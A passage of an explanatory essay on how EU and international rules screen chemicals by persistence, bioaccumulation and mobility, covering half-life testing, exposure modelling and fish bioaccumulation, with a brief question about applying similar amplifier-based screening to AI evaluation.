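# Screening chemicals by persistence, bioaccumulation and scale, and whether AI evaluation should do the same

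## Why some chemicals are regulated before their harm is known

Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) substances are chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and harm them. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), the oily liquids that once filled electrical transformers, are an example. For most chemicals, regulators estimate how much will reach the environment and whether that amount does damage. For PBT substances and a few related groups, European Union regulators rely mostly on other properties, such as how long the chemical lasts and how strongly it accumulates. For two of these groups, they require no evidence of toxicity.

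Some chemicals are regulated before their harm is known because they have properties that increase the total harm a chemical does, whatever the kind, including kinds nobody has yet discovered. These properties are amplifiers. A hazard-agnostic screen flags a substance by its amplifiers, without first identifying a specific harm. Regulators have used such screens, in stricter and looser forms, for about two decades.

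### The ordinary calculation, and where it breaks

Ordinary chemical risk assessment compares expected exposure with a level that should be harmless. An assessor estimates the concentration that a chemical will reach in, for example, a lake. This is the predicted environmental concentration (PEC). The assessor then uses toxicity tests to derive the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC), below which no harm should occur. The risk quotient is PEC/PNEC, and there is a case for controls when it exceeds 1.

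Suppose a factory discharges enough of a chemical each year to add 2 micrograms to every litre of a lake, and tests on aquatic life give a PNEC of 10 micrograms per litre. The quotient is 2/10, or 0.2, so the assessor approves the discharge. If the chemical breaks down within days, this estimate is cautious, because the actual concentration will stay far below 2 micrograms per litre.

Now suppose that half of the chemical takes five years to disappear, and that the lake loses it in no other way. Each year's discharge lands on top of most of what was there before. After five years the level is about 7 micrograms per litre. After ten it is nearly 11, and the quotient has passed 1, although the factory never discharged more than it did in the first year. Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, make the same point in general terms: if emissions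 of a persistent chemical hold steady or grow, the quotient keeps climbing and may in time cross the no-effect threshold. (Levels do flatten out eventually, but their modelling puts that decades away.)

The PNEC, the denominator of the quotient, can also change. Suppose that in year ten a laboratory finds damage to the immune systems of fish at much lower doses, and the PNEC drops from 10 to 0.5. The quotient rises to about 22. Even if the factory closes that day, a quarter of the chemical is still in the lake ten years later, and the quotient is still above 5.

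The chemist Walter Klöpffer thought it close to unavoidable that some chemicals would cause harm that tests had not predicted. His paper *Persistenz und Abbaubarkeit in der Beurteilung des Umweltverhaltens anthropogener Chemikalien* (1989, in German) compares the environment with a workplace. A factory has to protect only one species, adult humans, who are exposed for about eight hours a day, and toxicologists can manage that with careful extrapolation from tests on mammals. Protecting the environment means protecting all species, the ecosystems they form, and the water, air and soil they live in, and no test programme could cover more than a small fraction of these. Tests on single species also miss the combined effects of two pollutants, as well as harms other than poisoning, such as interference with the chemical signals that organisms use to communicate, or changes in how the atmosphere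 handles radiation. Klöpffer added that even an ideal set of tests would only reflect what scientists knew at the time.

Cousins and colleagues make the stronger claim that the number of possible effects is infinite, but the argument only requires that the tests leave large gaps.

Those gaps also exist for short-lived chemicals, so ignorance alone cannot justify treating persistent ones differently. The difference is that a ban quickly ends exposure to a short-lived chemical found to be harmful, while exposure to a persistent one continues for years or decades. Cleanup is feasible only at heavily contaminated sites, never in the open ocean. Klöpffer, borrowing an image from earlier German work, described every chemical in use as a large field experiment that can be stopped only if the substance degrades.

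### Persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity

Persistence (P) is how slowly a chemical breaks down in water, soil, sediment or air. Scientists usually give it as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the chemical to degrade. A chemical may persist because nothing in the environment destroys it, or because it never reaches the place where something would. Klöpffer gives the example of a substance that dissolves well in water and hardly evaporates. Reactive molecules in the air might destroy it quickly, but if a factory pipes it into a river, little of it reaches the air. A chemical can also break down into something more persistent, as the insecticide DDT does when it slowly turns into a closely related compound, DDE.

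Bioaccumulation (B) is the build-up of a chemical in an organism to levels above those in its surroundings or food. Matthies, Solomon and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting Information for Matthies et al. 2016*, distinguish it from two related terms. Bioaccumulation covers uptake by every route, including food, while bioconcentration covers only direct uptake from the surrounding water or air. Biomagnification is the rise in concentration from one step of the food chain to the next, such as from fish to the seals that eat them.

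Toxicity (T) is evidence that a chemical harms organisms at a given dose. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 253/2011* classifies a substance as toxic if long-term tests on aquatic organisms give a very low no-effect level, or if it qualifies as a carcinogen, a mutagen, a danger to reproduction or a cause of other chronic damage. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* added endocrine disruptors, which do harm by altering the hormone system.

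Of the three PBT criteria, only toxicity (T) identifies a harm. Persistence (P) describes how long a chemical lasts in the environment, and bioaccumulation (B) describes how much it builds up in living things. Both amplify whatever harm the chemical turns out to cause, whether that is cancer, infertility or something not yet identified.

### The reason given in REACH

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2006), often requires companies that register a chemical to assess its safety. Annex I sets out how to do this, and its section 4.0.1 requires a separate assessment for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) or very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). The section's stated reason is that all the long-term effects of these substances cannot be assessed, nor long-term exposure to them estimated,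 "with sufficient reliability".

The statement applies to both numbers in the quotient, so a value of 0.2 for such a substance is not reassuring, because neither number is very reliable. It also applies to PBT substances, even though assessors have by definition already established their toxicity. Meeting the toxicity criterion shows only that a chemical can do harm. Assessors still don't know what other harms it does, to which species, or how much of it will be in the sea in forty years.

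In the separate assessment, the company first compares the substance with the criteria for P, B and T. If the substance meets them, the company estimates how much of it escapes to air, water and soil across its uses, and how people and wildlife come into contact with it. According to the European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment* (2008), the company must then use that estimate to keep emissions as low as it can. The procedure does not set a safe level of emissions.

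Annex I asserts this unreliability without giving reasons. The preamble to the European Commission's 2023 regulation gives the reasons outlined above: concentrations do not readily fall when emissions do, and the long-term effects of the build-up are often hard to predict.

### Which rules still ask for evidence of harm

Most of the rules in force single out persistent chemicals only if they are also toxic.

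The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants (POPs), chemicals that last, accumulate and travel far from their source. Under Annex D, *Information requirements and screening criteria*, a government that proposes a chemical for listing must supply data on its persistence, bioaccumulation and long-range transport. It must also supply either evidence of adverse effects on health or the environment, or toxicity data that indicate a potential for damage. Where possible, it should compare the toxicity data with levels of the chemical found or predicted far from the source, which is a rough version of the ordinary quotient. High toxicity can also help a chemical meet the bioaccumulation criterion when the usual measurements fall short.

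After the screening, Article 8 of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020) requires a review committee to decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to lead to significant adverse effects. Under the same article, "lack of full scientific certainty" cannot stop a proposal at this stage. Governments can therefore list a chemical on incomplete evidence of harm, but they need some evidence.

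The EU's PBT class also has a toxicity criterion, which a substance must meet along with those for persistence and bioaccumulation. In the European Chemicals Agency's 2008 guidance, the vPvB class, for very persistent and very bioaccumulative substances, has no toxicity criterion. Under that guidance, assessors look at persistence first, then bioaccumulation, and turn to toxicity only if a substance meets the first two criteria without qualifying as vPvB. A substance stays in the screening even if early toxicity data suggest it is harmless.

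A second pair of EU classes works the same way for chemicals that travel with water and do not stick to soil. A substance has to meet a toxicity criterion to be classed as PMT (persistent, mobile and toxic), but not to be classed as vPvM (very persistent and very mobile).

| Rule | Amplifiers required | Evidence of harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk assessment (PEC/PNEC) | None | An estimate of the level at which effects begin |
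| Stockholm Convention | Persistence, bioaccumulation, long-range transport | Adverse effects, or toxicity data indicating potential damage; then a finding that significant effects are likely |
| PBT (EU) | Persistence, bioaccumulation | A pass on the toxicity criterion |
| PMT (EU) | Persistence, mobility | A pass on the toxicity criterion |
| vPvB (EU) | High persistence, high bioaccumulation | None |
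| vPvM (EU) | High persistence, high mobility | None |

EU lawmakers dropped the toxicity test for substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB), but these have to accumulate more than substances classed as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) and, in most environmental media, last longer. Cousins and colleagues would go further and regulate chemicals for high persistence alone, which as far as they knew in 2019 no jurisdiction did.

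The EU's warning labels somewhat blur the distinction between PBT substances, which must be shown to be toxic, and vPvB substances, which need not be. Since 2023 the hazard statement for a vPvB substance has read "Strongly accumulates in the environment and living organisms including in humans". The statement for a PBT substance is the same without the word "strongly". Neither mentions a disease or an injury. *New hazard classes 2023*, from the Irish safety regulator HSA, also lists the statements for the two mobile classes, which mention only long-lasting contamination of water resources.

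The vPvB and vPvM classes are still meant to prevent harm. Cousins and colleagues concede that concern about a chemical always comes back to its effects, and they defend persistence as a "placeholder or proxy" for effects that testing has not yet found. A hazard-agnostic rule is based on the assumption that chemicals with strong amplifiers will usually prove harmful, so it will sometimes restrict a substance that would never have done damage.

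### From Stephenson to the hazard classes of 2023

*The origin and evolution of assessment criteria for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals* (Matthies, Solomon and colleagues, 2016) traces public worry about persistent chemicals to the early 1960s. Klöpffer credits a 1977 paper by M. E. Stephenson with the first fully clear case for persistence as a criterion in its own right. Stephenson argued that a persistent material is a concern even when it causes no detectable damage, because it accumulates for as long as anyone releases it and the environment is poor at cleansing itself. Effects too small to matter at first could become important at higher levels, and by then it might be "extremely difficult if not impossible to do anything about it".

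According to Klöpffer, strict use of the criterion let Stephenson identify important pollutants that other scoring methods kept missing because the pollutants' toxicity figures were not alarming. The criterion was still slow to gain acceptance, because many persistent chemicals have low acute toxicity and are extremely useful, which makes harm seem unlikely at first.

Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on 22 May 2001 and kept the requirement for evidence of harm. The convention entered into force on 17 May 2004 with twelve chemicals on its lists. In REACH, adopted in December 2006, the EU included a class for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals and another for very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) chemicals, which doesn't require evidence of toxicity. In 2011 the Commission revised the criteria so that assessors weigh all the available evidence together.

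The 2023 regulation brought both classes into the EU's general law on classification and labelling, where they apply whether or not a company has registered the substance under REACH. It also created the PMT and vPvM classes, because mobile chemicals pass through wastewater treatment and can get through even the most advanced drinking-water plants. Companies must classify new substances under these rules from 1 May 2025 and those already on the market by 1 November 2026.

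Reliance on toxicity testing has not declined steadily. Stephenson's version was already more radical than the treaty that came a generation later, and every EU class defined without toxicity has had a toxicity-based class alongside it. Matthies and colleagues remark that both policy aims and science shape such criteria. How much evidence of harm to require depends partly on whether it is judged worse to restrict a harmless chemical or to release a harmful one that nobody can recall.

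Developers and governments face a similar decision with artificial intelligence. They test AI systems for specific kinds of harm, such as help with biological weapons, but any such list is probably incomplete. Should they also weigh properties that would make any harm worse, such as how much a system does without a person checking it, how many people use it, and how hard it would be to withdraw?

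## Measuring persistence and what it does to exposure

Under most rules, a chemical counts as persistent if its half-life exceeds a cutoff. The EU has separate cutoffs for water, sediment and soil, because the same chemical can disappear from a river in days and last for months in the mud underneath. A chemical is classified as persistent if its half-life exceeds any one of these cutoffs.

| Medium | Persistent if half-life exceeds | Very persistent if half-life exceeds |
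|---|---|---|
| Marine water | 60 days | 60 days |
| Fresh or estuarine water | 40 days | 60 days |
| Marine sediment | 180 days | 180 days |
| Fresh or estuarine sediment | 120 days | 180 days |
| Soil | 120 days | 180 days |

The half-life thresholds for persistence are partly conventional. Matthies and Beulke (2017), in *Considerations of temperature in the context of the persistence classification*, trace them to the Great Lakes, where Canada and the United States counted a toxic substance as persistent if its half-life in water was longer than eight weeks. A Canadian expert group later reviewed data on known pollutants, including PCBs, and chose six months for water and soil and a year for sediment. The 60-day threshold for water in international agreements was a compromise that negotiators reached together with the threshold for bioaccumulation.

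Finding the half-life is harder than choosing the cutoff. Assessors start with a cheap test in a flask, move on to expensive tests with real water and soil, and fill the gaps with field data and data on similar chemicals.

### Tests in a flask

In a ready-biodegradability test, a laboratory puts the chemical in a flask with microbes, usually from a sewage works, and waits 28 days. The chemical passes if at least 70% of the dissolved organic carbon disappears, or if oxygen use or carbon dioxide output shows at least 60% breakdown (Hughes, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025, *Developing a weight-of-evidence methodology for persistence assessment of substances in the environment*).

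The test conditions make degradation difficult because there are few microbes and a lot of the chemical. A pass is therefore good evidence of degradability, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) generally accepts it as showing that a chemical is not persistent. A fail is much weaker evidence of persistence. Whale, Parsons and colleagues (2021), in *Improving our understanding of the environmental persistence of chemicals*, report that substances known to degrade readily have a 20 to 80% chance of failing, and that results typically vary by 30 to 54%. This is partly because laboratories collect microbes from different places and lose much of the microbial diversity during preparation. Regulators treat a fail as a reason to test further.

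Passing the flask test can also be misleading. Phenanthrene, a hydrocarbon found in petroleum, passes, and one literature review therefore concluded that it was not persistent. Schäffer, Fenner and colleagues (2022) object in *To be or not to be degraded* that it lasts much longer in soils rich in soot-like carbon, where it sticks to particles and microbes cannot easily reach it.

The test has two variants. Enhanced tests allow up to 60 days or a larger vessel. Inherent tests use more microbes and less of the chemical, but when they are used to assess persistence, the chemical has to pass within 7 or 14 days, depending on the method. Hughes and colleagues doubt that many chemicals that fail the ordinary test would pass under those conditions. However, assessors may treat breakdown below 20% in an inherent test as evidence of persistence.

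Many chemicals have been tested for persistence only in a flask. Under REACH, companies that make or import less than 100 tonnes of a substance a year normally have to supply only a ready-biodegradability test, unless their safety assessment shows that more testing is needed. Above 100 tonnes, the more realistic tests become standard, with exemptions for readily degradable substances.

Assessors can also estimate degradability from chemical structure. The widely used program BIOWIN sorts chemicals into classes with half-lives in water from hours to years, and assessors multiply the half-life in water by 2 for soil and by 9 for sediment. Its developers built the models from surveys of expert opinion, and other scientists later calibrated them against measured half-lives for only 40 chemicals. These estimates are good enough to decide what to test next. Fenner, Zahn and colleagues (2026) write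 in *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals* that robust measured half-lives still exist for only a fraction of the chemicals in use.

### Tests in water, sediment and soil

Simulation tests come closer to real conditions. The three standard designs use surface water, sediment with water above it, or soil. The laboratory collects the material from an actual site, adds a low concentration of the chemical, and tracks the chemical for two to four months. The chemical usually contains radioactive carbon-14, so the laboratory can tell how much of the carbon is still in the original molecule and how much has gone into breakdown products, carbon dioxide or the soil itself.

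Results for a single chemical can vary widely, as a recent study of 6-PPDQ shows. This chemical forms when an antioxidant in tyre rubber reacts with oxygen, and it is highly toxic to certain fish. In *Microbial Transformation of 6‑PPDQ in Surface Water, Water–Sediment, and Soil*, Reemtsma, Seiwert and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests on it at 20 °C, using water from an English stream, sediment from two ponds, and four soils. They also ran the sediment and soil tests without oxygen.

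| Conditions | Half-life of 6-PPDQ |
|---|---|
| Surface water, with oxygen | 12–17 days |
| Water and sediment, with oxygen | 46–55 days |
| Soil, with oxygen | 27–141 days (median 61) |
| Water and sediment, without oxygen | 140–202 days |
| Soil, without oxygen | 214–887 days (over 10,000 in one calculation) |

Reemtsma and colleagues conclude from the tests with oxygen that 6-PPDQ would not count as persistent under ECHA's definition in water, sediment, or three of the four soils. That conclusion depends on several choices that matter for almost every chemical.

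**Temperature.** Degradation slows down in the cold. ECHA asks for half-lives at 12 °C, roughly the average for European surface waters, and assessors convert results from warmer tests with the Arrhenius equation:

half-life at 12 °C = half-life at 20 °C × exp[(Eₐ/R) × (1/285 − 1/293)]

Here Eₐ is the activation energy, by default 65.4 kilojoules per mole, R is the gas constant, and 285 and 293 are the two temperatures in kelvin. The factor is about 2.1, which would raise the half-life of 6-PPDQ in water to between 25 and 36 days, still below the cutoff of 40. But if the soil figures are also uncorrected, as they appear to be, the median rises from 61 days to about 130, above the soil cutoff of 120.

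Matthies and Beulke think this correction is a mistake. The cutoffs probably go back to half-lives measured at room temperature, so correcting only the new measurement makes the comparison uneven. They would test at 20 °C and compare the result directly with the cutoffs, as EU officials have advised for pesticides. Their argument works for comparing a chemical with known pollutants, but it is weaker for finding out how long the chemical will last in a European river, which is seldom at 20 °C.

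**Residues bound to soil.** Some of a chemical lodges in soil or sediment so firmly that ordinary solvents cannot extract it. It may have bonded permanently, or microbes may have built its carbon into their cells, but it may also be intact in tiny pores and can later escape. In the tests on 6-PPDQ with oxygen, about half of what had degraded ended up as such residue. Reemtsma and colleagues used harsher extraction to separate these kinds of residue, and counted the recoverable 6-PPDQ as still present.

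Without that extra work, agencies classify the residue differently. According to Jespersen, Trapp and Kästner (2024), in *Non-extractable residues (NER) in persistence assessment*, ECHA's updated guidance treats all the residue as undegraded chemical unless someone characterises it further, while the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses pesticides, treats it as degraded. Schäffer and colleagues cite the weedkiller atrazine as a warning against treating the residue as degraded. Atrazine's measured half-life is weeks to months, yet scientists still find traces in water and soil some thirty years after the EU banned it, probably because it leaks slowly out of soil pores.

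Tests can also overstate persistence. Whale and colleagues note that the standard sediment test uses much more sediment per litre of water than most rivers and lakes contain, so more of the chemical sticks to the sediment and less is available for microbes to break down.

**Persistent breakdown products.** A half-life usually describes only the original molecule, so it can leave out a longer-lived product such as DDE. After 60 days in stream water, about 7% of the 6-PPDQ remained, but only about a third of its labelled carbon had become carbon dioxide. More than half of the carbon was in other small molecules, most of which the team could not identify. Without the radioactive label, they would not have detected these unknown products.

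Persistence rules also differ between pesticides and industrial chemicals. The European Food Safety Authority classes the pesticide etoxazole as non-persistent, although up to 23% of it turns into a product of medium to high persistence. Schäffer and colleagues say that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) would have to treat etoxazole as persistent if it were an industrial chemical.

A four-month test cannot directly measure a half-life of several years. Analysts fit a curve to the decline they see and extend it, and small differences in the curve produce very large differences in the estimated half-life. This is how the same kind of test on 6-PPDQ in soil without oxygen could give half-lives of 214 days and more than 10,000 days.

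Some tests show no decline from which to calculate a half-life. In one 112-day soil test of hexabromocyclododecane (HBCDD), a flame retardant now listed under the Stockholm Convention, the laboratory saw no degradation. Hughes and colleagues entered the half-life as 112 days, or 238 after temperature correction, which puts HBCDD above the cutoff for very persistent. But the figure is little more than a placeholder for how long HBCDD lasts. *Cationic polyacrylamide copolymers (PAMs)* reports an experiment that followed a radioactively labelled polymer in soil for 913 days. The researchers could extract essentially all of the radioactivity from the top layer of soil after six months, and about 64% after two and a half years.

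### Field studies and similar chemicals

Field studies avoid some of these problems by measuring how fast a chemical disappears from a plot of land or a body of water, with real weather and real microbes. But it is hard to tell whether the chemical broke down or moved elsewhere, for example by evaporating or washing deeper into the ground.

Monitoring far from any source can also provide evidence of persistence. Researchers found HBCDD in Svalbard lake sediment laid down between 1973 and 1987, and a chemical that breaks down within days would have been unlikely to get there. Under ECHA's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment Part C* (2008), rising levels in remote wildlife can be the deciding factor for a chemical that accumulates strongly but narrowly misses the persistence cutoff. A high concentration alone is weak evidence of persistence because, as Cousins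 and colleagues point out, a short-lived chemical can also reach high levels if factories continuously release enough of it. To infer persistence from such measurements, assessors need to know how much of the chemical people released and how it travels.

The last resort is read-across, in which assessors apply the results for one chemical to a closely related one. EU regulators used it to class several fluorinated chemicals and a silicone compound as very persistent. The method saves time and money, but any error in the original test carries over, and assessors have to judge whether the chemicals are similar enough.

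These methods can be combined, so none has to be conclusive by itself. *A weight-of-evidence approach to assess chemicals*, a case study of phenolic benzotriazoles, had no standard degradation tests to rely on. It combined several independent kinds of evidence, each too weak by itself, and concluded that the compounds were very persistent.

### Why a longer half-life costs more than it seems to

One simple model of how half-life affects exposure is a single well-mixed box that a chemical enters at a constant rate E and leaves only by breaking down. A constant half-life means that the same fraction of the chemical in the box degrades each day. The average molecule then survives for a time τ, the residence time, which equals the half-life divided by ln 2 (about 0.693).

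If M is the amount in the box, it changes at the rate

dM/dt = E − M/τ

The stock grows until losses match emissions, which happens when M = E·τ. In the earlier lake example τ was 7.2 years, so with yearly additions of 2 micrograms per litre, the concentration would have levelled off at about 14 micrograms per litre.

Now suppose a government bans the chemical once the stock has levelled off. Emissions stop, and after a time t the amount left is E·τ·e^(−t/τ). Adding up what remains on every future day gives the exposure still to come:

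∫₀^∞ E·τ·e^(−t/τ) dt = E·τ²

This treats exposure as the amount present multiplied by the time it stays there, a crude measure but good enough for comparison. For example, two chemicals might have half-lives of 2 and 2,000 days, and each might be released at 100 moles per hour, or 2,400 a day (a mole is a fixed number of molecules).

| | Half-life 2 days | Half-life 2,000 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
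| Residence time τ | 2.9 days | 2,885 days | 1,000 |
| Steady stock E·τ | 6,900 mol | 6.9 million mol | 1,000 |
| Exposure after a ban E·τ² | 20,000 mol-days | 20 billion mol-days | 1,000,000 |

The square appears because persistence affects both how much of a chemical is present on the day of the ban and how long it takes to go away. Both are a thousand times greater for the long-lived chemical.

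The millionfold figure holds only if the ban comes after both stocks have levelled off. After one year of release, the stock of the long-lived chemical is at about 12% of its final level, and a ban at that point leaves about 120,000 times as much future exposure as for the short-lived one. Total exposure, before and after the ban, is the total amount released multiplied by τ, so for the same releases it is only a thousand times higher for the long-lived chemical.

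The exposure that a ban comes too late to prevent grows steeply with persistence. If a ban follows ten years of steady use, 57% of all the exposure from the long-lived chemical is still to come, compared with less than 0.1% for the short-lived one.

If the true half-life is twice the measured one, the same formulas give twice the final stock and four times the exposure after a late ban. That error is about the size of the temperature correction.

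### A model with air, ocean and soil

A single-box model does not account for chemicals moving around. Cousins and colleagues tested the effect of persistence in a simple global model with three compartments: the lowest 6,000 metres of the atmosphere, the top 100 metres of the ocean, and the top 10 centimetres of soil. Chemicals can move between the compartments, degrade in each of them, or leave the model for the stratosphere, the deep ocean or deeper soil.

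The team compared four hypothetical chemicals, A to D. A and C had half-lives of 2 days everywhere, and B and D had half-lives of 2,000 days. The tendency to dissolve in fatty material rather than water was a million times stronger for C and D than for A and B, which makes C and D much more likely to stick to soil. The model simulated releasing 100 moles of each chemical per hour into the air.

| | A | B | C | D |
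|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 2 days | 2,000 days | 2 days | 2,000 days |
| Preference for fat over water | Low | Low | High | High |
| Total stock (mol) | 6.92 × 10³ | 4.14 × 10⁶ | 6.94 × 10³ | 3.69 × 10⁶ |
| Lost by degradation (mol/h) | 99.9 | 59.8 | 99.9 | 53.2 |
| Lost by other routes (mol/h) | 0.1 | 40.2 | 0.1 | 46.8 |
| Time to reach 99.9% of final stock | 20 days | 33 years | 20 days | 48.5 years |

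(One figure caption in the paper gives 33 years for D. The table of results gives 48.5, and the discussion in the text agrees with the table.)

The half-lives differ by a factor of 1,000, but the stock of B is only about 600 times that of A, and the stock of D about 530 times that of C. The ratios are smaller because chemicals in the model can also leave for the stratosphere, the deep ocean or deep soil. A molecule of B would take about 12 years on average to leave by these routes if it never degraded. A degrades in days, so only 0.1% of it leaves before degrading, compared with 40% of B. These losses reduce B's average stay in the model from the 2,885 days that degradation alone would allow to about 1,700 days, which is about 600 times the stay of A.

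Those exits transfer the chemical to parts of the environment outside the model, as Cousins and colleagues state, rather than destroying it. A figure of 600 is right for the air, surface water and topsoil, but it understates the total amount of the chemical in the world.

The total also doesn't show where the chemical ends up. The concentration of D is only 136 times that of C in air, but about 119,000 times that of C in soil. Nearly all of C degrades in the air before it can settle, while D lasts long enough to fall to the ground, stick there and build up. For an organism that lives in soil, the increase in exposure would be far larger than the ratio of the half-lives.

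A chemical's tendency to dissolve in fat rather than water made little difference to the total. A stronger tendency moved the chemical from air to soil, but the model gave each chemical a single half-life for all compartments, so the move did not change how fast it degraded. That assumption is reasonable for the most persistent chemicals, which degrade slowly everywhere, but short-lived chemicals often last much longer in one compartment than in another.

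The team also let emissions rise steadily for ten years and then fall to zero over the next ten. The level of short-lived C followed emissions closely. The level of long-lived D kept rising for 4.5 years after emissions peaked, and it was still falling slowly long after they stopped. The single-box model above gives a lag of 4.3 years for the same emissions and half-life, so the delay does not depend much on the details of the model. Cousins, Ng and colleagues published a *Correction* (2019) to replace some wrong values on the concentration axis of the original graph for D, but the error did not affect the timing.

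The model is an illustration that nobody would use to predict the level of a real chemical. Its half-life of 2,000 days is not extreme. Some perfluoroalkyl acids, a group of very stable fluorinated chemicals, break down so slowly that nobody has been able to observe it happening, and their half-lives could be decades or centuries. Cousins and colleagues use the model to support their case for regulating on persistence alone.

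### How certain a half-life has to be

Industry scientists have objected that such a rule would rely heavily on tests that often go wrong. Whale and colleagues reported on a 2018 workshop in Helsinki run by the research arms of Europe's chemical and oil-refining industries. They argue that regulators should weigh all the evidence on a chemical, and make sure its apparent persistence is not an artefact of the testing, before acting on high persistence alone.

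One of their concerns is that microbes can become better at degrading a chemical after living with it for a long time, as laboratory work on the diabetes drug metformin shows. ECHA does not accept tests with microbes that have adapted to the chemical, so the tests it accepts may overstate how long a chemical lasts where people release it constantly. This is less of a concern in places the chemical reaches for the first time.

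Another proposal is to give more weight to overall persistence, the average residence time across the whole environment, and less to the worst single compartment. Suppose 90% of a chemical sits in soil with a half-life of 200 days, and 10% in air with a half-life of one day. Its half-life in soil makes it count as very persistent. But as the chemical quickly breaks down in air, more moves there from the soil, so its overall residence time is only about 14 days. Cefic LRI (2022), the chemical industry's research programme, wants common guidance on how to use such calculations. ECHA treats them as at best semi-quantitative. Caution is reasonable because the result depends on the share in each compartment, which changes with where the chemical enters the environment.

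Hughes and colleagues, with funding from oil-refining and cosmetics industry bodies, have turned the general idea into a procedure. Assessors score each study for reliability and relevance, and certain faults, such as using microbes already exposed to the chemical, reduce the score to zero. Assessors first try to judge persistence from simulation tests of good enough quality. If those don't settle it, a pass in the ready-biodegradability test does. Otherwise, assessors take a weighted vote of the evidence, in which simulation tests count for 3, screening tests and miscellaneous evidence for 2, and structure-based estimates and monitoring for 1.

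They tried it on HBCDD and found it very persistent, as regulators had. They admit that this was an easy case.

Schäffer and colleagues accept weighing the evidence, which EU law requires anyway, but they reject the conclusion that persistence is too uncertain to regulate on. Waiting for scientific certainty, they warn, would lead to "paralysis by analysis". Two of them, Kathrin Fenner and Andreas Schäffer, had also co-written the workshop paper. In the group's view, the tests reliably identify chemicals that degrade very quickly or very slowly, and are less reliable for those in between. Even for that middle group, they argue, conflicting half-lives often reflect real differences between soils, which better testing will not remove. They say regulators should give priority to a valid long half-life and not average it with shorter ones.

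Averaging half-lives can make a persistent chemical look like it breaks down quickly. Hughes and colleagues had two usable half-lives for HBCDD in sediment, 23 and 214 days after temperature correction. Their geometric mean is 70 days, well below the cutoff of 120, so on sediment alone an average would have classed HBCDD as not persistent, though governments have since listed it for elimination. The procedure Hughes and colleagues used avoids this by taking the longest half-life when there are four or fewer, but it takes the geometric mean when there are more. Averaging could therefore still put a thoroughly studied chemical below the cutoff when the longest-half-life rule would not. Schäffer and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

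The industry critics are right that many chemicals near the cutoff could fall on either side of it. A mistake there also has smaller consequences than one at the top of the range. After a ban, the stock of a chemical with a half-life of 180 days falls to 1% of its starting level in a little over three years, while a chemical with a half-life of 2,000 days takes 36 years to fall that far.

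## Measuring accumulation, mobility, spread and volume

A half-life shows how long a chemical lasts, but not where it goes. The chemical may collect in the fat of fish, seep through soil into a well, or drift to the Arctic, and scientists measure each of these separately. Regulators also count the tonnes that each company makes or imports, and use that figure to decide how much testing the company has to do.

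### Build-up in fish

The usual measure of bioaccumulation is the bioconcentration factor (BCF), the concentration of a chemical in a fish divided by its concentration in the water, when the fish takes it up only from the water. In the standard test, OECD 305, a laboratory keeps fish in water with a low, steady level of the chemical and feeds them clean food until the level in the fish stops rising. If the water contains 1 microgram per litre and the fish end up with 5 milligrams per kilogram, the BCF is 5,000 litres per kilogram, which means each kilogram of fish holds as much of the chemical as 5,000 litres of the water.

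The level stops rising when losses catch up with uptake. Mackay, Celsie and colleagues (2017), in *Bioconcentration, bioaccumulation, biomagnification and trophic magnification*, describe the balance with one equation:

dC_F/dt = k_R·C_W + k_D·C_D − (k_V + k_E + k_M + k_G)·C_F

C_F, C_W and C_D are the concentrations of the chemical in the fish, the water and the food. The fish takes it in through its gills (k_R) and its food (k_D), and loses it through its gills (k_V), in its faeces (k_E) and by breaking it down (k_M). Growth (k_G) dilutes what remains.

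In their worked example, a 10-gram fish lives in water containing 1 microgram per litre of a chemical that dissolves much more readily in fat than in water. The fish takes in 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight through its gills each day, and the four losses together remove 2.75% of the chemical in its body each day. If its food were clean, the concentration in the fish would level off at 0.5/0.0275, or about 18 milligrams per kilogram, which is a BCF of about 18,000. But the food is also contaminated and adds 4.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, so the concentration levels off at 182 milligrams per kilogram, ten times as high. The ratio of the concentration in the fish to that in the water, with food included, is the bioaccumulation factor (BAF), which is about 182,000 in this example. For a chemical like this one, a BCF test misses most of what a wild fish would carry because it excludes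 uptake from food.

### Octanol in place of a fish

Fish tests are slow and expensive, so assessors often start with the octanol-water partition coefficient, K_OW. To measure it, a laboratory lets the chemical spread between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that dissolves chemicals roughly as fat does, then divides the concentration in the octanol by the concentration in the water. The values cover so many powers of ten that scientists usually give the logarithm.

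If fat is the only part of a fish that holds the chemical, and the fish loses it only through the gills, then

BCF ≈ fat content × K_OW

For a fish that is 5% fat and a chemical with a log K_OW of 5, this gives 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000, which is the EU's cutoff for a very bioaccumulative substance. A log K_OW of 4.5 gives about 1,600, just under the lower cutoff of 2,000. In line with this, *A Model-Based Prioritisation Exercise for the European Water Framework Directive* says that assessors without better data can treat a chemical with a log K_OW of 4.5 or less as not bioaccumulative, unless they know of some other way it could build up.

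The formula is only a rough guide. Mackay and colleagues accept that it works only for some chemicals, because others attach to proteins or bond to tissue. The formula also ignores the animal's ability to break the chemical down, which matters even more for animals higher up the food chain.

### Up the food chain

The biomagnification factor (BMF) is a chemical's concentration in a predator divided by its concentration in the predator's food. If the BMF is 3 at every step of the food chain, a concentration of 1 unit in plankton becomes 3 in the animals that eat the plankton, 9 in small fish and 27 in large fish.

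The increase comes from digestion. As a fish absorbs the fat in its food, less material is left in the gut to hold the chemical that was dissolved in the fat, so more of the chemical moves through the gut wall into the body. Faeces can typically carry away only a tenth to a third of the chemical that the food brought in. Without any other losses, the concentration in the fish would settle at about 3 to 10 times that in its food.

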